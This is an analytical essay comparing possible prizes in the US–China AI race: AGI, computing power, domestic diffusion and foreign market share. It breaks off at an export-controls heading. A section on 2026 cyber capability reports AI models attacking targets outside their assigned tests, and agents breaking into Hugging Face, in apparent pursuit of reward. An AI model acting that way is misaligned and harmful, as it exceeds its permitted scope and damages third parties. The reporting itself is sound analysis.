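# What an AI race is a race for: frontier models, computing power or widespread use

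## What an AI race could be a race for

"The AI race" usually means the competition between countries, above all the United States and China, to lead in artificial intelligence. Governments, companies and newspapers often use the phrase but seldom say what the leader would win. When President Trump took it up in the summer of 2025, *AI's global race in the dark* (Axios, 2025) described a competition "with no clear prize or finish line".

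The omission matters because who is ahead depends on the measure. In late 2026, for example, China could trail the US on capability and still lead, as it claims to, in everyday use. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones. On use, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) that more than half of the country's population now uses AI that writes, draws or answers questions on request. A China Daily headline the day before made a wider claim: *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (2026).

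Surveys about who leads in AI can also combine different races. The International Chamber of Commerce asked 352 chambers in 113 countries who was ahead, and 50% named China against 38% for the United States. According to World Journal's *全球商會調查：中國AI競賽超美國 49%北美商會也認同*, a Chinese-language account of the survey, the race included both developing AI and applying it, so a chamber thinking of laboratories would have answered a different question from one thinking of factories. The two governments may also be judging different races. According to Turbov (2026), a Cambridge researcher, Washington looks at computing scale, market value and test scores, while Beijing looks at how deeply and widely AI has entered public services and industry.

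### Terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its parameters. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. A model can stop being a frontier model without changing if someone releases a better one.

Compute is the computing power available for AI, and it is used for both training and inference. Training makes a model by adjusting its parameters over huge amounts of data until it performs well. Inference runs the finished model for users, and every question they ask uses a little more compute. Much of the same hardware can do either job, so a shortage of compute can limit how good a country's models are, how many people they can serve, or both.

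Some developers keep their models' parameters secret and charge for access. Others publish the parameters, so anyone can copy, run and modify the model. Models published this way are open-weight, though many writers call them "open-source". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes most of China's leading models as open in this sense and most of the top American ones as closed.

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving and finds uses in most industries. People who see AI as one expect most of its value to appear in the industries that use it rather than in the firms that build it.

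The difference between adoption and diffusion therefore matters, though the words are often used as synonyms. Adoption is the point at which a person, firm or agency starts to use a technology. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through an economy, in both the number of users and the depth of use. The China Internet Network Information Center, which compiled the figures that Xinhua reported, found that 76% of the country's users had AI answer questions for them. A clerk who occasionally asks a chatbot a question and a firm that has rebuilt its quality control around AI each count as one adopter, though the firm uses AI much more deeply.

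### Two kinds of contest

In a first-past-the-post contest, whoever reaches a threshold first takes all or most of the prize. The Moon landing is the standard example, and the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says the country must win the AI race "just like we won the space race". The Moon race had one finish line that everyone could see, and landing second would have been worth much less. The margin hardly mattered, since an American crew that landed a week before a Soviet one would still have been first. Critics think Washington sees AI the same way. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, objects that Washington treats AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor".

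In a share contest, each side gains in proportion to how much it does, and several can gain at once. Suppose two countries have 100 factories each, and one puts electric motors into 60 of them while the other does so in 40. Both are richer than before. The second country loses nothing from the first country's lead, and it can go on to 50 next year.

In a first-past-the-post race for a prize worth V, the winner gets V and the loser gets little or nothing, however close the finish. In a share contest where each unit of use is worth v, a country with u units gets v × u. A country delayed by a month in the Moon race would lose nothing if the order of finish stayed the same, and nearly everything if the delay reversed it. A country that electrified its factories a month late would lose about a month of the gains.

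National power is relative, so a government may care a good deal about the gap between 60 and 40 even though both countries have gained. The types of race can also blend. A share contest can tip towards one side if users prefer what other users already have, and the winner of a first-past-the-post race may get only most of the prize, leaving some for whoever comes second.

### Four candidate prizes

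**The first AI past a decisive threshold.** The usual candidate for the threshold is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Brookings describes as AI that can match or exceed human performance across most cognitive tasks. Another is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The thought is that the first country across gets what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, spells this out as a durable and possibly permanent lead that reshapes the balance of power. (Alvin Graylin, a technology executive turned fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, sets out the idea in order to dispute it.)

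Before anyone reaches the threshold, people can mostly measure scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and use them to work out the lead, the number of months the trailing side needs to match what the leading side has today. Neither number shows how far away the threshold is. A six-month lead matters enormously if the threshold is five months away, and perhaps not much if it is ten years away.

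AGI is the only one of the four prizes that might have a finish line, and people disagree about whether it does. Contributors to Lawfare, a national security publication, argue that AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon. Graylin agrees and adds that America's nuclear monopoly lasted just four years. The nuclear example supports a slightly different point, though, because the atomic bomb did have a clear threshold. The United States crossed it first but could not stop the Soviet Union from crossing it too. So the claim that AGI is the prize requires both a finish line and a reason why the first to cross it would keep others out or gain something lasting before they arrive.

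**The largest stock of compute.** Chips and data centres are physical things, but sources measure computing capacity in different units. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026), a report for Korean readers, cites a figure from China's industry ministry of 2,185 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) for the national stock of AI computing power at the end of June 2026. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, uses electrical power instead and cites a forecast that China's capacity will rise from 10.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 28.9 in 2030. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing which chips are drawing the power, because newer chips perform more operations per watt. Some of the stock can also sit idle. The same ministry reports that the country's computing facilities as a whole run at 71.4%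 of capacity.

A country's share of compute also depends on whether it is counted by location or by the nationality of the firms running it. Späth describes a campus in Abu Dhabi that is planned to reach 5 gigawatts eventually and to host several American cloud companies. All of its compute would be Emirati by location, but a large part would be American by operator. He also points out that private corporations control most of the world's AI compute, so a "national" stock includes a lot of computing power that the government cannot simply direct.

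A race for compute has no finish line, because a rival can always build more and chips age. The comparison with factories and electric motors is also inexact, because the supply of advanced chips is limited. One side can improve its position by keeping chips from the other as well as by buying more. Compute is worth having only for the training and inference it makes possible, so people who name it as the prize are in effect betting that it determines who gets the other three.

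An AI race could be a race for the widest use at home, meaning diffusion through a country's own economy. One can count the people who use AI, the share of firms that use it, or tokens, which are the small units of text, sound or image that a model processes. Each count misses something. Tokens are popular in China because they reflect how heavily AI is used as well as how widely, and by Xinhua's figures daily use there rose from about 100 billion to more than 140 trillion in two years. That does not mean AI became 1,400 times as useful. *Are AI-generated short dramas a waste of computing power?*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, argues that tokens measure workload, not productivity or GDP, and that generating video takes far more computation than writing code. The newspaper had a motive for saying so, since it was answering the charge that Chinese tokens go on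 soap operas while American ones go on software, but the point applies to tokens in any country. NDTV Profit's *China Plans To Strengthen AI Token Standards In Computing Push* reports that in November 2026 China's data agency was still planning to improve the standards for measuring and billing tokens.

The share of people who use AI can't exceed 100%, but how deeply they use it has no known limit, because firms can keep finding new uses as long as the models improve. The race for widespread use is the clearest example of a share contest, since a Chinese hospital that uses AI well takes nothing away from an American one.

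**The largest share of users abroad.** Measures of this include downloads of a country's open-weight models, new models that developers elsewhere build on them, foreign sales of cloud services, and traffic on marketplaces such as OpenRouter, which give developers access to models from many companies. Many headlines about who leads in "global usage" rely on OpenRouter's weekly rankings, which cover only requests made through that site.

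Use is hard to count. A download may go unused, and, as Graylin notes of the Chinese laboratories, a developer cannot see what a foreign firm does with an open-weight model on the firm's own machines. He also recounts how Cursor, an American maker of programming software, released a coding model that turned out to be an adapted version of Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A programmer in Texas who uses Cursor's model is a user of American AI if we count products, but of Chinese AI if we count underlying models.

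The contest for the world's users has no finish line, but it is more rivalrous than the one at home. Shares add up to 100%, so one country can gain share only if another loses it, even while the total number of users grows. If programmers and their tools gather around one country's models, the market could tip toward that country, making the contest more like a race with a single winner.

### Existing attempts at the same sorting

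Graylin distinguishes four types of competition. A simple race is a race to a benchmark, with a clear finish line and a single winner. In an arms race, secrecy and denial dominate. An innovation race has many rounds and many winners, and his examples are robotics, AI agents and the integration of clean energy. A platform race never ends, and a side does best when others adopt its models and cloud services and join its developer communities.

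Bego (2026) of Chatham House, the London policy institute, suggests in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...* that three races run in parallel: towards the frontier (developing the most advanced AI), towards diffusion (spreading AI through the economy) and towards application (finding different uses for it). A country can be well placed in one and badly in another. For China in particular, Brookings lists efficiency (more performance from limited compute), adoption around the world (helped by open models) and physical integration (AI in cars, phones and robots). Both lists match the four prizes only roughly.

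| Candidate prize | Graylin | Bego | Brookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI past a threshold | Simple race, if the threshold is a benchmark | Frontier race, without AGI | No counterpart |
| Largest stock of compute | No type of its own; withholding chips is arms-race conduct | No race of its own; a barrier to entry | Efficiency, as a way round a shortage |
| Widest use at home | Innovation race | Diffusion and application races | Physical integration |
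| Largest share of users abroad | Platform race | No race of its own | Adoption |

The mismatch arises partly because Bego and Graylin classify different things. Bego's races are activities, while Graylin's types are closer to rules for competing. His arms race in particular describes how the sides behave, whatever they are after. Governments can compete for compute, foreign users or AGI with or without secrecy and denial.

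They also treat AGI differently. Graylin brings it in to argue that no such finish line exists. Bego leaves it out of scope because experts don't agree on what achieving it would mean, it seemed at least several years off, and the upheaval might be so great. Her frontier race is therefore a race to keep up with a moving frontier, with no decisive threshold. This suits her purpose, which is to ask how middle-sized countries might gain ground over a short period of fairly steady progress. She expects them, and China, to be better placed in diffusion and application.

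Späth argues that the type of contest depends on who is competing. For the United States and China he calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post", with frontier models, compute and talent helping to decide who dominates the world order. He thinks every other state is in a different contest, because open-weight models already give it AI that is good enough for its strategic needs. Graylin might agree about the other states, but he rejects the claim about the United States and China because he expects any lead in software to be temporary, even between them. Späth also thinks open-weight models tend to catch up with the frontier within months, so the two are closer on the facts than their descriptions of the race suggest. They differ on whether a country can do anything irreversible in those months.

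## The case that reaching the most capable AI first decides the contest

People who think the AI contest can have a lasting winner have to explain why the first country to build the most capable AI could stop others from matching it, when the United States could not stop other countries from building the atomic bomb. They argue that AI will automate AI research, which will speed up progress and turn a small lead into a large one. The leader would then use that lead to gain military or economic dominance before anyone else catches up.

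Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In his version, the prize is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He argued in the essay's chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

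A similar idea reached Congress five months later. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first among the ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report. They defined AGI as matching or beating humans in every cognitive domain and able to "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". They asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and sought a defence rating that would give AI suppliers national priority. The Commission did not explain in the recommendation why being first would matter so much. The chapter it comes from, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), starts from the general premise that a lead in technologies with "first mover advantages" tips the balance of power. Whether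 AGI is such a technology depends on something like Aschenbrenner's chain of reasoning.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept much of this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), but they advise against racing to build the most capable AI first because they think rivals would sabotage the leader before it succeeded. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

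### How a lead of months could become a lead of decades

Recursive self-improvement could be fast, because a laboratory whose AI is as good as its own researchers can put many copies of it to work day and night. A sudden burst of self-improvement is often called an intelligence explosion. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Aschenbrenner expected one to produce vastly superhuman AI about a year after AGI.

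Some experts find the speed-up plausible. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), more than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. The survey measures only opinion, but AI agents already do a good deal of the programming at the leading laboratories, and Rendall and colleagues think this is arguably an early stage of the loop. They also cite sceptics such as the philosopher David Thorstad.

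If the tenfold figure is right, a country six months ahead would be five years ahead at the old pace, and a country two or three years ahead would be 20 or 30 years ahead. Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence with the Gulf War of 1991, in which he puts the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

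When the follower reaches the same threshold six months after the leader, however, its research speeds up too, so it remains six months behind. Whether the gap in capability then grows depends on whether progress keeps accelerating. If progress levels off because ideas get harder to find or experiments take time, the follower closes in. To decide the contest, the leader therefore has to do something decisive during the six months or use them to stop the follower from crossing the threshold.

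Theft could remove even the six months. Aschenbrenner worried that Chinese spies could easily steal the key algorithms from American laboratories, or copy the parameters of a finished AI system that does AI research and start an intelligence explosion of their own. A thief willing to take less care could even finish first. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, gives reasons to take the worry seriously in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI in 2023, and American prosecutors accused a Chinese national of stealing AI trade secrets from Google.

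Aschenbrenner also put a date on it. In a passage that *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024) reproduces, he predicted that America would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. The window closed in June 2026. Chinese developers did pick up important American methods in that time, but some of them came without any burglary. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, says the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. He adds that OpenAI made this kind of model much easier to reproduce just by announcing its own, with a graph of how performance rose with the compute spent on each answer. Chinese models still trail by months on most evaluations, so whatever has leaked has not wiped out the lead. (A successful theft might of course stay secret, so a lack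 of public cases proves little.)

Aschenbrenner expected Washington to treat all this as a security emergency and eventually take over the leading laboratories. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog review of his dated forecasts, Dubach finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Dubach notes that commercial deals and looser export controls went against the security response Aschenbrenner had predicted.

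A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that spying gets much harder once AI does the research, because no human employees would know the important secrets and no human spy could join a company staffed by AI. If that is right, theft threatens the lead mostly before the research is automated. This would require AI systems that reliably keep secrets and a data centre that rivals can't break into, and nobody has yet run such a laboratory.

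### A sudden military advantage

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage that AI could give a country. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue its adversaries even though their nuclear weapons still deterred an all-out attack, for example with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a state's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove the nuclear deterrent, leaving rivals subject to the leading country's will. AI might do this by revealing where submarines hide, by finding every mobile missile launcher, or by making missile defence good enough to stop retaliation.

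Aschenbrenner thought the larger prize was likely. He imagined better sensors, vast numbers of tiny drones, and factories building thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

The political scientist James Fearon disputes this step in the same Perry World House volume. He argues that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability, the condition in which each side can destroy the other no matter who strikes first. In Rendall and colleagues' summary of his argument, even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures a nuclear power could take.

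The attacker has a harder job than the defender. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. At least one launcher is therefore more likely than not to survive, and one may be enough to destroy a city. Even with a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher, the attacker would face a nearly one in ten chance that at least one survived. The defender can lower the attacker's odds by adding launchers, moving them more often or building decoys.

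This calculation treats each launcher's survival as independent of the others. But a single intrusion into the system that sends launch orders could disable them all, and their number would then hardly matter. Aschenbrenner also has an answer in principle, which is that superintelligence will find methods we can't foresee. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we can't conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat may be hard to imagine without being improbable. Both points seem fair, so the strategic monopoly remains possible, but nobody can sensibly estimate its probability.

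Sceptics, including Fearon, raise a second problem, which also applies to conventional weapons. Even a brilliant design has to be procured and produced, and people have to learn to use it. The Gulf War illustrates this better than it does Aschenbrenner's point, because the coalition won with aircraft, sensors and guided bombs it had already built and fielded in large numbers. If superintelligence designed the equivalents tomorrow, its owner would still need factories, materials and trained crews before it had anything like the coalition's advantage.

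This objection mostly doesn't apply to software, which is why hacking matters so much to the argument. Aschenbrenner thought the first superintelligences might be decisive "even before being broadly deployed", and hacking was the first method he named. For hacking, a country would need only the model and enough compute to run it. His other examples, drone swarms and biological weapons, would still have to be physically produced.

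### Evidence from cyber capability in 2026

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. Seven months earlier, the company had for the first time treated a new model as one level below that. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI then restricted Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI considers these abilities dangerous enough to restrict, so they have security value before they are widely used.

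The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran a pre-release version of Astra in simulated networks with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that in 29.2% of runs the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment through software those targets relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3% of runs.

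Nobody had asked for these attacks, so the rates reflect a model's inclinations as well as its skill. An equally capable but better-behaved model would score near zero. But Astra needed the skill to finish the attacks, and a nearly fivefold rise between models from one company suggests that a modest lead can bring some advantage in this field.

AI that no customer was using harmed a real company in July, when OpenAI agents in a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack.

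All this is good evidence that having the best model first gives a government a temporary military advantage, but weak evidence that it decides the contest. A government with early access could probably find more weaknesses in its own systems and in other people's. Shutting down a rival's armed forces would require far more than that. The AI Security Institute tested the model only in simulation, and armed forces can isolate their most important systems from outside networks. A country can also use the months of its lead to repair its own software, and the repairs keep working after the follower catches up.

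### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls speculative, Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could become dominant without attacking anyone, by growing until it makes up most of the world economy.

Under ordinary growth, it couldn't. If two countries both grow at 3% a year, the larger one stays larger by the same proportion for ever. Davidson thinks AGI may change this, because a country could then turn output into more workers by building computers and robots. More output would buy more labour, which would make more output. He models it with the equation

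Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. In this equation, a country's growth rate at any moment is k times its output, so bigger countries grow faster.

If a leader has an output of 1, a follower has 0.8 and k is 0.05 a year, the leader starts out 25% larger and growing at 5% a year, against the follower's 4%. The leader is 50% larger after ten years, three and a half times as large after 18, and six times as large after 19. The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 20, which is impossible in a real economy, so it can only describe a period before physical limits slow growth. Davidson says most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth a great deal.

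Davidson then considers objections. One is that countries trade, so the size of a trading bloc matters more than the size of a single country. The United States, with 25% of world output, would lose to the other 75% if they traded among themselves, so it would need more than half. Davidson finds it plausible that the US could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a comparable rise would take the US to about 70%. The US and its allies together already have more than half. Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs, but a bloc growing this fast might accept a temporary fall in output in order to break away.

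Davidson can't fully answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader's inventions. He calls this "technological diffusion", meaning spread to rivals abroad rather than use at home. Companies would want to sell AI services abroad, buyers would learn from the products, and blocking the sales would make the leader poorer. Davidson also expects most manufacturing to stay outside the US after AGI, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. For example, American AI might tell workers in German factories how to build better robots, but the robots would be in Germany. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop the copying.

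For any of this to work, AI also has to spread very quickly at home. Davidson says output would have to double every couple of years, which means growth of about 41% a year. If the AI industry is 5% of an economy and everything else keeps growing at 3%, the AI industry would have to become more than eight times as large in a single year to bring overall growth to 41%. Growth that fast has to come from factories, farms, building sites, power stations and hospitals that use AI and the machines it designs.

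The equation shows the same thing. Davidson gives every country the same k, but a country that puts AI to work faster would presumably have a higher one. If the leader's k stays at 0.05 and the follower's rises to 0.07, the follower grows at 5.6% at the start, faster than the leader, and overtakes it despite starting with a smaller economy.

Davidson imagines a firm with a monopoly on the best AI and, on a generous assumption, $1 trillion of physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If others catch up in nine months, the firm's stock of factories and robots must double every month to overtake the rest of the world's before then. He has estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double after AGI, though he now thinks the firm would have a better chance if its AI had already gone through an intelligence explosion.

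Aschenbrenner also relied on the economic route. He suggested growth in the tens of percent a year, enough for the leaders' GDP to "trounce" everyone else's within a decade. At 30% a year, an economy grows almost 14-fold in ten years, while one growing at 3% grows by about a third. A lead that large requires growth across the whole economy, so the country that wins by this route may be the one that uses AI fastest rather than the one that invents it first.

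Davidson suggests one other way a temporary economic lead could become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country far ahead might claim most of the rest before anyone else got into space. He is unsure whether the leader could claim a larger share of that energy than its share of world output, and rivals would have strong reasons to object.

### Whether rivals would wait

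Both routes take time, which a rival may not allow. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a survey of arguments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if only the US had superintelligence. That would mean the end of Communist Party rule or of China's standing as a great power. A government that believed this would have little to lose by acting early.

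Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on this and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Any state that bid for sole control of superintelligence would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project, by degrading a training run through covert hacking or, at the extreme, by striking the data centres. They argue that this threat already restrains the great powers, because sabotage is easier than building the AI. They recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

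Rendall and colleagues doubt such threats would work so neatly. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a project, and it is hard to picture the US or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival over computers that seem harmless. But they don't rule out such a bombing, especially if everyone could see an intelligence explosion under way. There is a precedent for taking that kind of risk in the Cuban missile crisis, when Washington risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles.

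If the threat of sabotage does deter, as MAIM claims, no country gains a decisive advantage by being first, and countries compete for ordinary advantages instead. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this consequence and recommend that states strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI, make chips at home and keep dangerous AI from terrorists. They call successful adoption "a determining factor in national strength". If sabotage doesn't deter, the leader may still gain a decisive advantage.

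### The risks of running the race

Aschenbrenner thought racing would make the world safer, because a country two years ahead could spend six months making sure it could control its AI, which a country only two months ahead would not dare to do. He also thought a treaty on superintelligence would be too easy to break, so the best hope was for the United States to gain a lead large enough to impose safety rules on everyone else.

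Rendall and colleagues answer that a race for superintelligence carries three risks: being overtaken, war, and losing control of the AI. At most one side can win, and it may not be the United States. A race would speed up the automation of military decisions and spread fear that the balance of power was shifting. It would also take time, money and cooperation away from making AI do what people intend. They cite the Hugging Face break-in among the evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward.

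They also find gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. He seemed to assume that China would not start a preventive war and that Washington, once dominant, would make safety a priority. They say the Trump administration has shown little concern about keeping superintelligence under control. An American monopoly could also help a dictator at home. China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they worry that American talk of a race may persuade it to start.

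Most of this is consistent with the premise that whoever reaches the most capable AI first wins. The danger of being overtaken, and much of the danger of war, are serious because the winner might gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues dispute that this premise is enough to justify racing, because that also depends on how bad it would be to come second.

Whether racing is worth the risk depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that without racing the US has a 60% chance of reaching the most capable AI first, and that whoever gets there first has a 5% chance of losing control of it. Racing raises these chances to 80% and 20%. The chance of an American victory with the AI under control rises only from 57% to 64%, while the chance of losing control quadruples. If a controlled American victory is worth 1 and loss of control is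 worth 0, racing is the better choice only if a controlled Chinese victory is worth less than about 0.32. With these numbers, racing makes sense for someone who thinks living under Chinese dominance would be almost as bad as human extinction, but not for someone who thinks it would be half as good as an American victory.

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would make the first judgement. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think leaders in a close race might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

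## The case that computing power is the prize

The automated researchers that would drive an intelligence explosion would run on chips, and so would AI hacking agents and the systems directing new factories. Some analysts therefore watch a country's total computing power more closely than its best model. A country can match a rival's model with a fraction of the rival's chips, but it can't use the model as much.

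Lennart Heim, a specialist in compute policy, set out this case in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year, which overestimated their progress, but he thought a match would be no reason for Washington to panic. He compares chips to production lines. A manufacturer with one line can make a flagship product as good as any competitor's, but it can't make many, each one costs more, and it has no spare line for trying new designs. Similarly, a Chinese laboratory can gather enough chips to train one competitive model, because even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. But China lacks the compute to support many laboratories, run many experiments and serve users at home and abroad.

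Heim treats AI systems as "virtual employees" that do the work of remote colleagues, and the number an economy can employ depends on its compute. With roughly ten times China's compute, he argues, the United States could put ten times as many to work in drug discovery, logistics and AI research.

Other analysts share the premise but value compute for different reasons. In a Hudson Institute piece, David Feith stresses that scale is an advantage in frontier AI because developers with more chips can train larger models and run more experiments. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats compute as a means of winning a first-past-the-post race to AGI. Heim sees it mainly as a limit on how much AI a country can use, which makes the race, on his view, a contest over share.

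### How many agents a stock of chips can run

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, producing tokens as it goes. The number of agents a country can run at once is

agents = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

Suppose the United States has 10 million chips and China has 1 million, each chip produces 300 tokens a second, and each agent needs 30 tokens a second. The United States can run 100 million agents and China 10 million. Now suppose the Chinese model needs only a third of the computation for each token. Each Chinese chip then produces 900 tokens a second, so China can run 30 million agents. The United States still has ten times as many chips but can run only 3.3 times as many agents.

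Training puts the country with fewer chips further behind. If each country sets aside 500,000 chips to keep its models at the frontier, the United States has 9.5 million left for agents and China has 500,000. China can match the model, as Heim says, but doing so takes half its chips. The United States would then have 19 times as many chips for agents, and could run about 6 times as many agents after allowing for the more efficient Chinese model.

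Chips also differ widely in how much work they can do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks compute, has an index of how many agent requests a chip can handle at once, which depends on memory and connections between chips as well as raw speed. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language account of the index, Nvidia's recent GB300 chip can do about eight times the agent work of its older H200. If all the American chips in the first example were GB300s and all the Chinese ones H200s, the 3.3-fold lead would become 27-fold. That figure is probably too high, because the GB300 managed only about half its predicted output in a test on the Chinese model Kimi K3.

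The formula counts agents without measuring what they achieve. An agent that reasons at length uses more tokens on the same task, so a country whose agents each used three times as many tokens would have only a third as many agents. It might still get more done if those agents finished jobs that agents using fewer tokens got wrong.

### Who has how much

China "leads the world in AI computing power", according to *In numbers* (2026), an infographic in the state newspaper China Daily. Qian and Liu's *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a supporting count by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an official institute, which found that China has 39% of the world's "intelligent computing" capacity and the United States 31%. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and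 about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

The Chinese approach adds up the rated speed of a broad set of machines. A 2022 Chinese compute index, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, put China's share of the world's computing power at 33%. It listed 19.6 million general-purpose servers and 500,000 AI servers that China had shipped in the previous six years. The 39% figure covers only AI computing, but a count done the same way would still include older and weaker chips that are of little use for a frontier model.

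Epoch AI counts advanced AI chips by following them through customs records, which it can do because nearly all of them pass through Taiwan for packaging (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies on weaker ones. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch's data, shows the American share of new computing power rising from 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026.

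The two sides may not disagree much about how much computing power China has. China's industry ministry put the national stock at 1,882 exaflops at the end of March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a yardstick, is rated at about a thousandth of an exaflop, so the official stock equals about 1.9 million H100s. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 imply about 2 million.

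The conflict is mostly about the American stock. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the ministry's figure for June 2025 as 788 exaflops. If that was 39% of the world total, a 31% share would give the United States the equivalent of about 630,000 H100s, at a time when Heim was describing single clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. Either the institute missed most of the American stock or its shares describe an earlier year. The ministry's series also deserves some caution, because it more than doubled in nine months and passed the 1,037 exaflops that the market researcher IDC had projected for the end of 2025.

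Epoch AI's figures also vary with which chips it counts. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by then, about a third of China's total, which would raise the share to between 7% and 8%. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented chips may supply another two-fifths of the compute China uses. Adding those would bring the share to about 12%, though the estimates come from different teams and may overlap.

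Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership database but measures power in gigawatts, which puts China's share at about 11%. Chinese companies' chips do less computing per watt, so China's share of the power is larger than its share of the computing.

| Count | What it includes | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official institute, cited by Qian and Liu | "Intelligent computing" capacity | 39% | 31% |
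| Heim for RAND | Total AI compute, 2025 | 12% | 77% |
| Epoch AI, by destination | Advanced chips delivered since 2022, including Chinese-made ones | About 10% | 72% |
| Epoch AI, by owner | Leading AI chips sold by the end of 2025, without smuggled or rented ones | Just over 5% | At least 71%, held by five companies |
| Europe 2031, by power | Gigawatts, from Epoch's ownership data | About 11% | Not given |

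Counts of advanced chips are more informative about agents and frontier models, and they show an American lead of roughly six or seven to one. Heim's shares give a ratio of 6.4, rather than the ten he used in his argument. The lead could be somewhat smaller because Chinese data centres are hard to observe, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch's separate data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound.

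### Export controls

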